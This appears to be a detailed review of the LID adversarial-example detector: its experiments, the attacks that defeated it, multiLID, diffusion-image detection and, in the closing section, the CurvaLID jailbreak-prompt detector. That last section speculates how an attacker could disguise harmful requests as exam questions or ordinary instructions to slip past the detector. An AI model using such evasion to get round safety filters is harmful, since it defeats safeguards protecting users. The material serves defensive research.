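Ma and colleagues trained one network per dataset, with accuracies of 99.29% on MNIST, 84.56% on CIFAR-10 and 92.18% on SVHN. They discarded the test images the network misclassified, then used 80% of the rest to train the detector and 20% to test it. On CIFAR-10, this excluded about 15% of the clean images. These are probably the ones most likely to cause false alarms, since a network that misclassifies a clean image often gives two classes similar scores.

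The experiments used five attacks:

- FGM takes a single step along the gradient that most increases the network's error.
- BIM-a takes many small steps of this kind and stops once the label changes.
- BIM-b takes 50 small steps whether or not the label has changed.
- JSMA changes a few pixels drastically, two at a time.
- Opt searches for the smallest change that fools the network.

Ma and colleagues compared LID with two earlier measures. Kernel density measures how densely the training images of the predicted class surround an input in a late layer. Bayesian uncertainty measures how much the network's predictions vary over 50 runs with random units switched off. The table gives the AUC in percent for the LID detector and for one that combines the two earlier measures.

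| Dataset | Detector | FGM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | Opt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LID | 96.89 | 99.60 | 99.83 | 92.24 | 99.24 |
| MNIST | Density + uncertainty | 82.43 | 99.20 | 98.81 | 90.12 | 95.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 82.38 | 82.51 | 99.78 | 95.87 | 98.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Density + uncertainty | 70.40 | 81.33 | 98.90 | 88.91 | 93.77 |
| SVHN | LID | 97.61 | 87.55 | 99.72 | 95.07 | 97.60 |
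| SVHN | Density + uncertainty | 86.86 | 83.63 | 99.52 | 93.19 | 90.66 |

LID did better in all 15 comparisons. The margins are largest for FGM, at 11 to 14 percentage points, and are 4 to 7 points for Opt. Six are below two points, although the paper describes all the margins as large.

The comparison doesn't show how much dimension itself contributes to detection, because the LID detector used one number from every layer while the other used only two numbers in total. A fairer test would give both detectors the same layers, for example by replacing each LID estimate with the average distance to the same neighbours. Ma's code includes a function for average neighbour distance, but it uses a single layer, and the paper reports no detection results for it.

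The detector is weakest on CIFAR-10 against FGM and BIM-a, with AUCs of about 82%. If it separated FGM images perfectly from clean ones, its AUC for separating them from noisy images would be only about 65%. The size of the change can't explain the weakness, because BIM-a changed CIFAR-10 images more than Opt did (0.48 on average, compared with 0.37), yet the AUC against Opt was 16 points higher.

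Where the attacks stop may explain part of this difference, if being between two classes raises an image's estimates in the last layers. In the released code, Opt looks for an image that only just gets the wrong label. Each step of BIM-a can move a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.28, so its last step may carry the image well past the boundary. The near-perfect result against BIM-b doesn't fit this explanation.

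Only the dense and softmax layers at the end of the CIFAR-10 network separated images from the Opt attack from the others. The input and the 17 convolution and pooling layers supply 18 of the vector's 26 entries, so most of the vector adds little on its own.

Lu and colleagues reran the detector with Ma and colleagues' networks and default settings. Against the optimization attack at its lowest confidence, they got an AUC of 99.05% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as Ma and colleagues' result, and 89.19% on MNIST, ten points below it. Their attack accepted any wrong label, while the attack in the released code targets a random wrong label, which may account for some of the gap. The detector flagged 89% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and 59% on MNIST. Ma and colleagues reported only AUCs for these experiments, so readers can't tell how many attacks their detector would catch at a low false-positive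 rate.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

In the main experiments, the detector was trained on the same attack it was tested on, although a real defender usually doesn't know which attack to expect. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a 2021 review, kept this design when it reran the detector, training and testing on one attack at a time.

Ma and colleagues therefore also trained a CIFAR-10 detector on FGM, the simplest attack, and tested it on the other four.

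| Attack in the test | AUC, trained on the same attack | AUC, trained on FGM |
|---|---|---|
| BIM-a | 82.51 | 82.30 |
| BIM-b | 99.78 | 91.61 |
| JSMA | 95.87 | 89.93 |
| Opt | 98.94 | 93.32 |

The detector still works on attacks it wasn't trained on, but it makes more mistakes. For the Opt attack, the share of pairs in which a harmless image scores above an adversarial one rises from about 1% to nearly 7%. The paper concludes that the regions produced by different attacks have similar dimensional properties. A simpler explanation is that all these attacks push images towards a wrong class in the same network, so they disturb the late layers in similar ways.

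In one of these tests, a detector based on Bayesian uncertainty did far worse than chance. It had an AUC of 2.65% against BIM-b when trained on FGM, compared with 97.32% when trained on BIM-b itself. The two numbers add up to almost 100%, so the measure separates the images equally well in both cases but in opposite directions. FGM images have unusually uncertain predictions, so the detector learned to flag high uncertainty. BIM-b pushes images so far into the wrong class that their predictions are more stable than those of clean images. A detector based on LID could fail in the same way if an attack lowered LID estimates instead of raising them.

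### The adaptive test

All the attacks so far were oblivious, meaning that they ignored the detector. Ma and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which tried to fool the classifier and keep the LID estimate low at the same time. It minimized

(size of the change)² + *α* × (classifier term + LID term)

The classifier term is small when the network gives the wrong label, and the LID term is meant to be small when the image's LID estimate is low. The constant *α* weights these two terms against the size of the change to the image. For each image, the attack searched for the best *α* between 0.001 and 1,000,000. It computed LID only at the layer just before the softmax.

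Ma and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 images from each dataset. It failed against a detector that used only this one layer 100% of the time on MNIST, 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and 97.2% on SVHN. It failed every time against the full detector on all three datasets. They concluded that including LID in the attack's objective doesn't make detection harder, and contrasted this with kernel density, where a similar attack had succeeded.

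The attack probably failed because it was poor, rather than because the defence was strong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that choosing the nearest neighbours is not differentiable and that gradients give little guidance. Another problem is that the released code divides the LID estimates in a batch by their overall size before adding them to the objective, so halving every estimate would leave the LID term unchanged.

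Ma and colleagues say their aim is to understand adversarial regions "and thereby derive potential defenses". Lu and colleagues likewise say LID was proposed for analysing these regions, not for defending against attacks. On that reading, a successful attack on the detector would not refute the main point of Ma and colleagues' paper. But Ma and colleagues also make a claim about defence when they list the detector's robustness to the optimization attack among their contributions.

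### Adversarial images compared with their own originals

The algorithm makes the adversarial images from the clean batch and then measures their distances to that same batch, so each adversarial image's possible neighbours include its own original. For a new input, Ma and colleagues specify a batch of normal training images, which wouldn't contain the original. But they generated and scored the test images with the same steps as the training images, so each adversarial test image also had its original among its possible neighbours.

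If the printed formula is taken literally, this could distort the results. The paper does not discuss this effect, which is inferred here from the algorithm. Suppose a clean CIFAR-10 image has an LID estimate of 20 in pixel space and its farthest neighbour is 10 away. If an attack moves the image by 0.37, the original is then 0.37 away, far closer than any other image. That one short distance would lower the estimate from 20 to about 5, and noise of the same size would have the same effect.

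In the late layers, the attack moves an image much farther than the noise does. Noisy images, unlike adversarial ones, would still have their originals very close by, which would keep their estimates low. The detector could then be partly measuring how far each image has moved from its original, which a deployed detector can't do because it doesn't have the original.

The released code does use these paired batches, but it adds a step that the printed formula omits. For every image, whether clean, noisy or adversarial, it discards the smallest distance and uses the next *k*. For a clean image, this discards its distance of 0 to itself. For a noisy or adversarial image, it discards the distance to the original whenever the original is the nearest image, which removes most of the distortion.

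Two of the published results suggest that the experiments also discarded this distance. Under the printed formula, a detector using only pixel-space estimates should separate altered images from clean ones with an AUC of about 75%, but Ma and colleagues found no useful signal in pixel space. Noisy images should also have had lower estimates than clean ones at the softmax layer, but the two curves overlapped. The public code can't settle the question because it is a later revision with changed networks.

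Discarding the smallest distance still leaves a smaller bias. In the late layers, an attack can move an image so far that its nearest neighbour is a clean image other than its original. The code then discards the distance to a genuine neighbour, whereas for clean and noisy images it usually discards only the distance to the image itself or to its original. If distances follow the power law and *k* is 20, losing the nearest genuine neighbour raises the estimate by about 16% on average. Even if the attack had no other effect on the distances, this could raise the AUC at a single layer from 50% to about 67%.

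A bias of this size can't explain AUCs near 99%, but it could matter for the weaker results, and it favours the detector in the layers where the signal is strongest. Lu and colleagues' rerun doesn't resolve the issue, because they used the default settings and don't mention the pairing. Measuring every test image against a batch of unrelated training images, which is the paper's procedure for new inputs, would remove the bias.

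## Why the detector failed under stronger tests

Ma and colleagues' most effective attack, Opt, searched for images that the network barely misclassified. In the same year, two other groups tested the detector on images that the network misclassified with high confidence, and the detector missed most of them.

### High-confidence examples pass as clean

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018. They had to design special attacks for several of the defences, but an oblivious attack was enough to defeat LID. They attacked only the classifier, aiming for high confidence in the wrong label, and then ran the detector on the resulting inputs.

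No pixel value changed by more than 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about four of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The network's accuracy fell to 2%. The detector flagged 3% of the altered images and 2% of the unaltered test images, which is hardly better than flagging images at random.

Athalye and colleagues had two detectors, one that Ma and colleagues had trained on Opt and one of their own, trained on the single-step attack FGM. They don't say which one produced the 97%. They also report the result at only one threshold, so the AUC is unknown.

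The paper's summary table instead lists 5% accuracy for LID with changes of up to 0.031. Accuracy at this limit should be 2% or less, because the larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does. The table may count an attack as failed whenever the detector flags the image. The attack would then succeed on 98% × 97%, or about 95%, of the images, which leaves 5%. But the paper doesn't explain the figure, and this reading doesn't account for the two different limits. At either accuracy, the detector gave almost no protection. In the same table, a network trained on adversarial examples kept 47% accuracy at 0.031.

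### Why the original adaptive attack had failed

Ma and colleagues' own adaptive attack tried to change the label while keeping the LID estimate low, and it never got past the full detector. Athalye and colleagues treat this complete failure as a warning sign, because the attack could change an image by any amount. In principle it could have turned an image of a cat into a genuine photograph of a dog, which the network would normally label "dog" and the detector would normally pass. Images that would get past the detector certainly existed, so the attack failed because it searched poorly, and its failure is not evidence that the detector is robust.

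The attack searched by following a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small step lowers the objective fastest. For a fixed set of neighbours, the LID estimate changes smoothly as the image moves, so it has a gradient. But as the image moves, other clean images replace some of its *k* nearest neighbours, and the gradient contains no information about the replacements.

The gradient can be badly misleading. Suppose an input lies at the centre of a plane and *k* is 3. Four clean points lie around it: 1 unit above, 1 unit below, 2 units to the right and 2.05 units to the left. The first three are the nearest neighbours, and the maximum-likelihood formula gives 2.16. The effects of the upper and lower points cancel, so following the gradient moves the input left, away from the farthest of the three neighbours.

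A step of 0.5 to the left would lower the estimate to 1.86 if the three neighbours stayed the same. But after a step of only 0.025, the point on the left becomes closer than the one on the right and replaces it as a neighbour, and the full step raises the estimate to 4.59. A step of 0.5 upwards would have lowered the estimate to 1.73, but the gradient at the starting point has no upward component.

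Neighbours are replaced even sooner in high dimensions, where they are all at similar distances. If distances follow the power law with an LID of 20, the 21st neighbour is on average only about 0.25% farther away than the 20th. When Athalye and colleagues penalized high LID in this way, the resulting images were either not adversarial or still flagged by the detector.

Kernel density, the older measure that a similar attack had defeated, doesn't have this problem. It adds up smooth contributions from the training images, so no image suddenly enters or leaves the calculation. Ma and colleagues took the contrast between the two attacks as a point in favour of LID. But it may show only that the LID estimate has a less useful gradient, which wouldn't stop an attacker who doesn't use it.

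### Training on high-confidence examples

The failed detector had been trained on low-confidence examples, so better training might have fixed it. Lu and colleagues tested this with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which Ma and colleagues call Opt. The attack has a confidence parameter, *κ*, which sets how far the wrong label's pre-softmax score must exceed every other label's. At *κ* = 0 the wrong label only needs the highest score, while at *κ* = 10 the softmax gives it a probability of at least 99.9%.

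The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 in percent. In the "same *κ*" columns, the detector was trained and tested on examples with the same confidence level. In the "mixed" columns, it was trained on all five levels together.

| *κ* | AUC, same *κ* | Detection rate, same *κ* | AUC, mixed | Detection rate, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.05 | 89.17 | 84.18 | 44.58 |
| 10 | 93.87 | 65.35 | 83.18 | 43.05 |
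| 20 | 83.24 | 43.18 | 82.24 | 42.67 |
| 30 | 82.87 | 43.31 | 82.00 | 43.69 |
| 40 | 82.87 | 40.38 | 82.09 | 41.65 |

Even a detector built with knowledge of both the attack and its confidence level missed more than half of the adversarial examples at *κ* = 20 and above. Lu and colleagues give no false-positive rates, so these detection rates can't be compared directly with Athalye and colleagues' 3%.

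They conclude that mixed training ruins the detector. On CIFAR-10, this is true at low confidence, where mixed training halves the detection rate, but from *κ* = 20 upwards the two kinds of training differ by little more than a percentage point. On MNIST, mixed training also lowered the detection rate at *κ* = 40, from 49% to 39%.

A likely reason is that the logistic regression has only one weight for each layer. If low-confidence examples have unusually high estimates in the last layers and high-confidence examples do not, no single set of weights suits both. *ML-LOO* (2019), which proposes a competing detector, also found that LID did not effectively detect a mix of low- and high-confidence examples. It found the same weakness in the detector that combines density and uncertainty, and in one that measures how far an image's activations lie from the centre of each class.

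The table may exaggerate the decline because the detector's harmless examples include images with random noise of the same size as the attack. Higher confidence usually requires a larger change to the image, so the noise also grows as *κ* rises. This makes the noisy images more unusual and harder to distinguish from attacks. Athalye and colleagues' comparison with unaltered images does not have this problem.

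### Examples made on another network

Lu and colleagues also made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on another, whose detector had been trained on the same attack at the same confidence level. On CIFAR-10 at *κ* = 0, the detector flagged only 1% of them, but most were harmless to the second network, which still labelled 96% of them correctly.

The published rates imply that the detector caught almost none of the remaining 4% of images, which did fool the network. The network labelled 96.30% of all images correctly, and 95.28% were both labelled correctly and let through by the detector. The difference, about 1% of all images, is the share that the detector flagged even though the network had labelled them correctly. The detector flagged about 1% of images in total, so almost all of those it flagged had not fooled the network.

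At *κ* = 40, about 16% of the images fooled the second network. By the same calculation, the detector caught about 38% of these, close to the 40% it caught when the attacker used the target network directly. Using another network therefore seems to matter less at high confidence, where the detector already misses most attacks.

### A by-product of stopping at the boundary

Athalye and colleagues ask whether a large LID is a fundamental property of adversarial examples or "a by-product of certain attacks". It would be a by-product if estimates were high only for images that an attack leaves between two classes, and returned to normal when the attack pushed the image further into the wrong class.

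The fall in detection on CIFAR-10 fits this explanation, as do most of the results of *MEAD* (2022), a framework for testing detectors against several attacks at once. On MNIST, the AUC of the LID detector fell from 88.1% to 74.3% as the limit on the total pixel change rose from 5 to 30. When the detector was set to catch 95% of the attacks, its false-positive rate was 41.5% at the smallest limit and 65.6% at the largest. If distance from the clean data were the main cause of high LID estimates, larger changes should have been easier to detect.

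One of the four attack types in this test showed the opposite trend, with the AUC rising from 88.4% to 92.7%. Its objective uses Gini impurity, which is highest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes. An attack that increases Gini impurity presumably keeps images between classes however much it changes them, so this exception also supports the by-product explanation.

Being near the boundary is evidently not enough to make an example easy to detect. Lu and colleagues tested the elastic-net attack, which also penalizes the sum of the absolute pixel changes. At *κ* = 0, its examples should also lie just past the boundary, and the detector had trained on them. It still caught only 43% or 65% of them on CIFAR-10, depending on the rule the attack used to choose its final image.

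BIM-b's images probably lie well past the boundary, yet Ma and colleagues' detector recognized them almost perfectly. Perhaps they lie so far into the wrong class that they no longer resemble that class's clean images either. If so, the hardest examples to detect would be those about as deep inside the wrong class as clean images usually are.

Lu and colleagues' MNIST results are consistent with this idea. Detection of the Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 59% at *κ* = 0 to 31% at *κ* = 30, then rose to 49% at *κ* = 40. Detection of both versions of the elastic-net attack fell and recovered in a similar way. Detection did not recover on CIFAR-10, but the confidence levels tested may have been too low for that to happen. To settle the question, we would need the LID estimates for each layer and confidence level, which neither group published.

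### Detectors that learn particular attacks

The detector learns its weights from examples of attacks, so it can learn what distinguishes those attacks rather than what adversarial examples have in common. Ma and colleagues argued against this, reporting that a detector trained on FGM achieved AUCs between 82% and 93% on four other attacks.

*Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) repeated the test with much worse results. On CIFAR-10, an LID detector trained on the single-step attack FGM scored 89 on that attack but only 66 to 68 on BIM-a, BIM-b and Carlini–Wagner. On MNIST, it scored 29 on Carlini–Wagner. The scores appear to be AUCs in percent, in which case the MNIST detector usually ranked attacked images as less suspicious than harmless ones. The paper uses these scores to promote its own detector, but the comparison is uneven because that detector was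 trained on attacks other than FGM. Still, the LID results alone cast doubt on Ma and colleagues' claim that a detector trained on one simple attack accurately detects the others.

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* reports more favourable results for LID, which did much better than density and uncertainty against many attacks, as in Ma and colleagues' original comparison. However, training on stronger attacks such as Carlini–Wagner gave the detector a high false-positive rate on every dataset except MNIST. It also performed poorly against attackers with partial knowledge of the system.

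The review found distance-based detectors ineffective on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and attributes this to the high dimension of the data. The number of classes may also matter. A batch of 100 images, the size that Ma and colleagues used, has on average one image for every two classes, so nearly all of an image's neighbours come from other classes, whether the image is clean or adversarial.

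### How little the score constrains an image

The detector reduces the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image to a single weighted sum and flags the image if the sum is too high. To escape detection, an adversarial image only has to keep that sum below the threshold. Even a single condition can be hard to meet with small changes to the original image, but Athalye and colleagues' 97% result shows that it was easy in practice.

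The estimates also leave out much of what makes an adversarial image unusual. They depend only on ratios of distances, so an image can be twice as far from the data as a clean one and still look normal. They also ignore the neighbours' labels. Suppose an attack makes a network label a cat as "dog" with high confidence. The image's neighbours may still be mostly cats in the early layers but dogs in the last layers. Comparing the labels across layers would reveal the contradiction, but the estimates can be normal in every layer. The later multiLID keeps a separate log ratio for each neighbour, which restores some detail, but it still leaves out the overall distance and the labels.

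In *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020) found that adversarial images formed clusters in a network's last layer that overlapped with the clean images of the class they imitated. Their first demonstration used an attack designed to move images towards the centre of the wrong class, so some overlap was inevitable. They also reported overlaps in an ordinary classifier and in the networks of existing detectors, including LID. If an adversarial image lies among clean ones, its distances to them are unlikely to reveal that it is adversarial.

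Joe and colleagues also tested the LID detector against attackers who knew how it worked, using Ma and colleagues' code and trained networks. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded on 96% to 100% of images under limits on the largest pixel change, the total change or the Euclidean length of the change. Attacks that could alter only 20 pixel values succeeded on 72% of images when they had to produce a particular wrong label, and on 92% when any wrong label would do.

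Joe and colleagues ran the same tests on a network with no defence, flagging images whose predicted label had a low probability. On CIFAR-10, the LID detector did slightly better than this rule in some tests and no better in the rest. On MNIST, attacks succeeded more often against LID in all ten tests, although the two detectors used different networks. Joe and colleagues were promoting their own detector, but their results agree with those of Athalye and colleagues, who had no competing detector.

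Like Ma and colleagues' failed attack, these attacks included the LID score in their objective. But the LID term may have contributed little, because high-confidence examples can pass the detector without it. The attacks' success therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the gradient problem had gone away.

### Does LID still characterize adversarial regions?

Ma and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant the detector as a defence, and that LID should be used only to explore the properties of adversarial examples. This answers the criticism that the detector is insecure, but the same experiments also put the claim about adversarial regions in doubt.

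Ma and colleagues attribute an adversarial example's high LID to the dimension of the adversarial region it lies in. Examples that the classifier barely mislabels lie at the edge of this region, while those it mislabels with high confidence lie well inside. If the region's dimension caused the high LID estimates, they should be at least as high inside as at the edge. But the detector, which relies on those estimates, lost most of its ability to detect adversarial examples as the classifier's confidence in the wrong label rose.

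A detector's failure doesn't prove that high-confidence adversarial examples have low LID. Their estimates might be raised in layers to which the detector gave little weight. This could explain the failure in Athalye and colleagues' test, where the detectors had learned from other attacks. It is a less likely explanation for Lu and colleagues' result, because their detector could adjust its weights to the same attack at the same confidence. If the estimates had clearly distinguished these examples, the regression should have used them.

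The results are compatible with the theory of LID. A neighbour estimate describes an input's distances to a sample of clean data, and an input can get a wrong label without having unusual distances. Networks also misclassify some clean images, which come from the data distribution. Adversarial examples from a particular attack can still have higher estimates on average, as Ma and colleagues found. But a higher average is of little use for detecting an input that someone has chosen, because an attacker needs only one image with a normal estimate and the wrong label.

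## Keeping every neighbour distance: multiLID and later detectors

The neighbour estimate turns *k* distances into one number by averaging their log ratios. Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, argued that this average discards useful detail, because it mixes the growth rate close to an image with the growth rate farther out. Their alternative, multiLID, keeps the log ratios as separate features. For the *i*-th of *k* neighbours, the feature is

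−ln(*r*ᵢ/*r*ₖ)

Two made-up points with five neighbours each show what an average can hide.

| | Relative distances | LID estimate | multiLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | 0.28, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 1 | 3.64 | 1.27, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0 |
| Point B | 0.68, 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 1 | 3.64 | 0.39, 0.36, 0.33, 0.30, 0 |

Point A has one very close neighbour and then a gap, while point B has four neighbours at middling distances. Their LID estimates are the same, but the first multiLID entry is enough to distinguish them.

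With 20 neighbours and 13 layers, multiLID describes an image with 260 numbers, compared with 13 for the 2018 detector. Only 247 of them can vary, because the last entry for each layer is always 0. Lorenz and colleagues also replaced the logistic regression with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features. The forest can therefore learn that a value is suspicious when it is either too high or too low, which a regression with one weight per feature cannot.

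### Is the extra information about dimension?

If the power law holds exactly, the average contains all the information in the distances about the LID, because the likelihood depends on the neighbours' relative distances only through the sum of their logarithms. Points A and B have practically the same sum, so they support any given dimension almost equally. Anything multiLID detects beyond the average must therefore be something other than the LID, such as a gap or a cluster among the neighbours that makes the distances depart from the power law.

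Lorenz and colleagues give the high variance of LID estimates when the dimension is high as one reason for their method, but keeping the ratios separate does not reduce that variance.

### Perfect scores on six attacks

Lorenz and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. Three of their six attacks were also in the 2018 experiments: FGSM (called FGM there), BIM and Carlini–Wagner (Opt). The other three were new:

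- PGD takes many small steps like BIM, but from a random starting point.
- AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn until one succeeds.
- DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between classes.

FGSM, BIM, PGD and AutoAttack could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. For each attack, the detector trained on 1,600 clean and 1,600 attacked images. The test used a balanced set of 400 images. The neighbours came from minibatches of 100, as in 2018.

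The table gives the AUC, in percent, of the single-value LID detector with logistic regression on wide residual networks. The detector used the same layers as multiLID.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.5 | 100.0 | 89.1 |
| BIM | 96.9 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| PGD | 99.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| AutoAttack | 96.7 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepFool | 94.7 | 60.7 | 60.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 91.2 | 56.3 | 62.0 |

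MultiLID with a random forest scored 100.0% in all 18 cases, and again in 12 more with another type of network on the two CIFAR datasets. With logistic regression, it still scored 99.8% against DeepFool and 99.9% against Carlini–Wagner on ImageNet, so nearly all of the improvement came from keeping the ratios separate rather than from the forest.

The choice of layers mattered too. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the single-value detector's AUC against PGD rose from 73.8% to 93.0% when it used the last activation layer of each block instead of those used in an earlier study. The random forest relied mostly on the last layers, which is consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that the signal appears late in the network.

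In Lorenz and colleagues' tests, the single-value LID detector caught images made by BIM, PGD and AutoAttack with a limit of 0.031. These attacks probably produce high-confidence mistakes, as did the images that Athalye and colleagues got past the 2018 detector. The results differ because Lorenz and colleagues trained the detector on the same attack and settings they tested it on, whereas Athalye and colleagues' detectors had learned from other attacks.

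A perfect score on a few hundred images also doesn't rule out false alarms. If 200 of the test images were clean and the detector flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could still be about 1.5%.

Perfect detection of DeepFool is surprising because the attack changes an image so little, and the way the batches were put together may have helped. Lorenz and colleagues thank Ma and colleagues for releasing their code, which pairs altered images with their originals and can therefore discard a genuine neighbour of an attacked image. The remaining ratios then all move up by one place, a shift that is partly hidden when the ratios are averaged but visible when they are kept separate. Lorenz and colleagues don't say whether their batches contained the originals, so it is unclear how much this matters.

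### When the attack changes

An appendix to the multiLID paper reports how detectors trained on one attack perform on another. The most striking results are for detectors trained on DeepFool with ImageNet. The last column gives the share of images that multiLID with a random forest classified correctly, and the other columns give the AUC in percent.

| Attack in the test | LID, regression | multiLID, regression | LID, forest | multiLID, forest | Accuracy, multiLID, forest |
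|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 52.2 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 55.8 |
| BIM | 1.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 51.9 |
| PGD | 0.3 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 50.6 |
| AutoAttack | 0.0 | 0.8 | 38.4 | 27.8 | 38.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 61.6 | 64.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 89.4 |

An AUC of 0.0% means that the LID detector rated every clean image as more likely to be adversarial than every AutoAttack image. The estimates can still separate the two groups, because the same kind of detector reached 100.0% when trained on AutoAttack. But the regression had learned only a weak pattern from DeepFool, and AutoAttack moved the weighted sum of estimates in the opposite direction.

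The reversal may occur because the attacks stop in different places. DeepFool stops just past the boundary between two classes, while AutoAttack can use its full perturbation budget and probably pushes many images deep into the wrong class. In the late layers, LID estimates can be high between classes and low deep inside one. Carlini–Wagner also looks for a minimal change and shifts LID in the same direction as DeepFool, which is consistent with this explanation. Whatever the cause, the reversal is strong evidence against the simple rule that adversarial images have higher LID than clean ones.

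Random forests avoid the reversal for BIM and PGD but not for AutoAttack, where the AUC of 27.8% varied widely between runs. Even an AUC of 100.0% did not guarantee accurate classification. When trained on DeepFool and tested on BIM, multiLID ranked the images perfectly but classified only 51.9% of them correctly, barely better than chance, because nearly all the scores fell on the same side of the threshold. A defender would need examples of the new attack to correct the threshold.

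This combination of a perfect ranking and a useless threshold would arise if the clean test images had also been in the training set. A random forest gives very confident predictions on images it was trained on, so it would give these the lowest scores and every unfamiliar image a higher one, attacked or not. The paper doesn't say whether the transfer tests reused clean images. If they did, the AUCs of 100% would come from memorizing those images rather than from recognizing a new attack.

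Keeping the ratios separate brings no clear benefit in these tests. Over all pairs of different attacks on ImageNet, the average AUC with a random forest is about 74% for multiLID and 75% for single-value LID. On CIFAR-10 with the wide residual network, multiLID does better, with 94% against 91%. With logistic regression, multiLID's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 50.0% for every pair of attacks, even where its AUC is above 99%.

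Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They note that they evaluated each attack separately with constant settings, and that anyone deploying the detector would first have to test it against attackers who disguise their images. They explicitly do not claim to have solved the problem. They ran no adaptive test, so the perfect scores don't show whether multiLID would withstand the kind of attack that defeated the 2018 detector.

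### Images from diffusion models

The same multiLID features can also separate images when no attack is involved. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lorenz, Durall and Keuper, 2023) uses them to tell generated images from real ones. Earlier detectors often looked for a grid-like pattern that older image generators leave in an image's frequencies, but diffusion models leave it less clearly.

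Their method passes each image through ResNet18, a standard image network, with random weights. It computes ten log ratios at each of eight layers and gives the resulting 80 numbers to a random forest. MultiLID on raw pixels worked poorly. Trained weights were no better than random ones, so the signal doesn't depend on the network having learned to recognize objects. The type of classifier mattered a lot. On CIFAR-10 images and their generated counterparts, random weights gave 100% accuracy with a random forest and 67% with logistic regression.

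The datasets covered faces, animals, rooms, churches and art, with images from 32 to 768 pixels a side. They included pictures that Stable Diffusion users had requested and CiFake, which pairs the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 with 60,000 generated ones. Accuracy was 100% on every dataset when the images were not blurred or compressed.

Lorenz and colleagues compared multiLID with five other detectors on bedroom photographs and images from seven diffusion generators, using 800 images per class for training. MultiLID again classified every image correctly, while the best competitor, F3-Net, averaged 98%. MultiLID also identified which generator had made each image without any mistakes, while the best competitors averaged 94%. The only such task it had trouble with was telling images made by diffusion models from those made by generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator.

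The results were much worse for unseen generators. A detector trained on real bedrooms and one generator's output did poorly on the other generators' output, and the same happened with faces, cats and churches. Lorenz and colleagues call the transfer "very low" and list it as a drawback. Three of the bedroom generators used the same trained network with different procedures for removing the noise, and multiLID could tell even these apart. It seems to recognize traces of a particular procedure rather than a property that generated images share.

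Accuracy also fell, to between 51% and 71%, when Lorenz and colleagues trained a detector on unprocessed images and tested it on images they had blurred or saved with JPEG compression. Accuracy returned to 100% when they processed the training images the same way. Photographs posted online have often been compressed and resized, so a detector would need training images that cover whatever processing they have undergone.

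Given this fragility, the detector may have partly learned how the files were processed. Real photographs in web collections have usually been compressed, while freshly generated images may not have been, and that difference would be enough to separate two datasets. It is also unclear whether the reference images used as neighbours were real, generated or both, because the paper's description of the method mentions only "a minibatch" of examples. If each image's neighbours came from its own group, the features would reveal which group it belonged to, and a new image of unknown origin could not be measured in the same way. Lorenz and colleagues tested ordinary processing rather than deliberate attempts to evade the detector.

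### Prompts to language models

Language models also face adversarial inputs, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. Applying LID to a prompt requires choosing what counts as a point. In *CurvaLID*, Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025) first treated each word of a prompt as a point and the other words of the same prompt as its possible neighbours. They had expected adversarial prompts to have a higher average LID, but the average was about 10 for most datasets of both adversarial and benign prompts.

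The nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and very common words such as articles and conjunctions. Removing these made the estimates far more stable but did not separate the two groups. A single dimension for the whole cloud of words in a prompt did not separate them either. It mostly tracked the prompt's length, with a correlation of 0.92.

Yung and colleagues then represented each whole prompt as one point. They trained a small network to identify which of four collections of harmless prompts a prompt came from, and computed LID on the activations just before its output. The average LID was 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for harmless ones. These numbers may not be on the usual scale, because the formula in the paper is the method-of-moments estimate multiplied by the number of neighbours *k*. This factor doesn't affect the ranking of prompts or the ratio between the two averages.

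The full detector combines this value with two measures of how sharply the direction changes from one word's vector to the next. On 2,519 prompts, half of them adversarial, it had an accuracy of 99.2%. It detected every adversarial prompt and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the harmless ones. A version trained without any adversarial prompts, which only flagged outliers, reached about 90%.

The harmless test prompts came from the same four collections that the network had been trained to recognize. Such training pulls each collection into a compact group, so a prompt from anywhere else is likely to fall outside these groups and have a high LID, whether or not it is harmful. High LID may therefore mean only that a prompt is unfamiliar. A test in nine other languages doesn't rule this out. The detector was over 99% accurate there, but the adversarial prompts were in languages such as Korean and Swahili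 while the harmless ones came from the four English collections, so a program that recognized English would have done just as well. To separate the two explanations, the detector would have to be tested on harmless prompts from a source that is new to it.

None of the paper's main experiments involve an attacker who writes prompts to evade CurvaLID. Such an attacker might try to make a harmful request resemble an exam question or an ordinary instruction, since the network places those kinds of prompts in its compact groups.

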